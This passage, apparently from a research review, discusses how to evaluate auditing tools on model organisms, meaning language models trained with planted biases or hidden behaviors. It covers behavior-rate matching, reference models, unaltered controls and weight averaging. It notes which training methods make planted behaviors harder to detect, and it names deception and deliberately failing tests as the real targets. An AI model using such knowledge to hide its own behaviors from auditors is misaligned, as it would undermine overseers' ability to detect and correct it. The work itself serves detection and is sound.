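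Wang and colleagues' medical models also give no reason to expect a general rule. These were 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a bias related to a patient's race, gender or age. Among the models with a racial bias, those with better medical knowledge had more revealing Jacobian-lens readings (a correlation of 0.49). Among the models with a gender bias, those with better chat quality had less revealing readings (−0.40). They describe all these links as correlational and do not claim that preserving a model's ability makes it easier or harder to audit.

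Researchers also disagree about how damaged existing model organisms are. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) argues for much more natural ones, but a commenter on the post considered most of its evidence of damage "quite weak". Some researchers now measure damage routinely. For instance, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) compares its models' general ability with the base model's.

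### What a test needs to report

A study that compares model organisms should report how often each one shows its behavior. AuditBench includes models trained in different ways, but its researchers did not match their behavior rates, so a tool may do better on one version because the behavior is stronger. Szablewski and colleagues did match the rates, but only roughly in some cases. Among the OLMo models that favor Italian food, the rates range from 9.2% to 14.5%, a relative difference of more than 50%. The language model that judged this behavior agreed with the reference labels only 89% of the time. Such errors can't explain the 20-fold gap between the submarine models, where the model with the lower rate had the higher score.

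The study should also cover several training methods, because the tool might fail on models trained another way. The 95% confidence interval for a hit rate on 20 altered models accounts for chance in which models the researchers trained, but not for this possibility. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including students of DPO models, which are hard to read and take much less computation to train than models made by integrated training.

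The study also needs unaltered models as controls. Even without special training, OLMo mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its replies to military prompts. When the researchers used sparse autoencoders without a reference model, the unaltered Gemma model scored above their noise threshold on prompts about food or the military. Without this control, they could have mistaken its ordinary knowledge of these subjects for a planted behavior.

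Results should include tests with and without a reference model, because the scores can differ a lot. The submarine model that scored 68.7% with a reference scored about 0.001% at the same layer without one. A developer can usually use an earlier version of its own model as the reference, but an outside auditor may not have access to one. Activation oracles also gave roughly the same results for all the OLMo models that favor Italian food when there was no reference, but results that varied widely between those models when there was one. A training method that makes a behavior hard to find in one setting may therefore make no difference in the other.

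The results also depend on the choice of reference model. Szablewski and colleagues repeated their tests with a model that had gone through the same DPO stage without the planted behavior. Activation oracles and steering often gave similar results with this reference, but the logit lens gave very different ones.

Researchers could also make better matched models by averaging weights. If W₀ contains the original model's weights and W₁ the altered model's, Wang and colleagues use

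W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

where q is between 0 and 1. For one model with an age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, while its medical accuracy and its reasoning moved closer to the original's. At 0.6, the bias became too weak to meet their standard. Models with q between 0.8 and 1 could show whether a tool's success depends on side effects of training, since the bias hardly changes.

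Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion parameters, and the *Pando* models have about two billion. Larger models may store behaviors differently, and harmless habits such as recommending Italian food may be poor substitutes for deception or deliberately failing tests. The integrated models are also only partly realistic, because the researchers changed just one late stage of training. They expect behaviors learned earlier in training to be harder to detect, but they have not tested this.

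How realistic a model organism needs to be depends on its purpose. A commenter on *Three types of model organism* (2026) points out that researchers build some model organisms as worst cases, to find out how hard a behavior could be to detect. The students of DPO models may be useful for that purpose even if no developer would produce such a model by accident.
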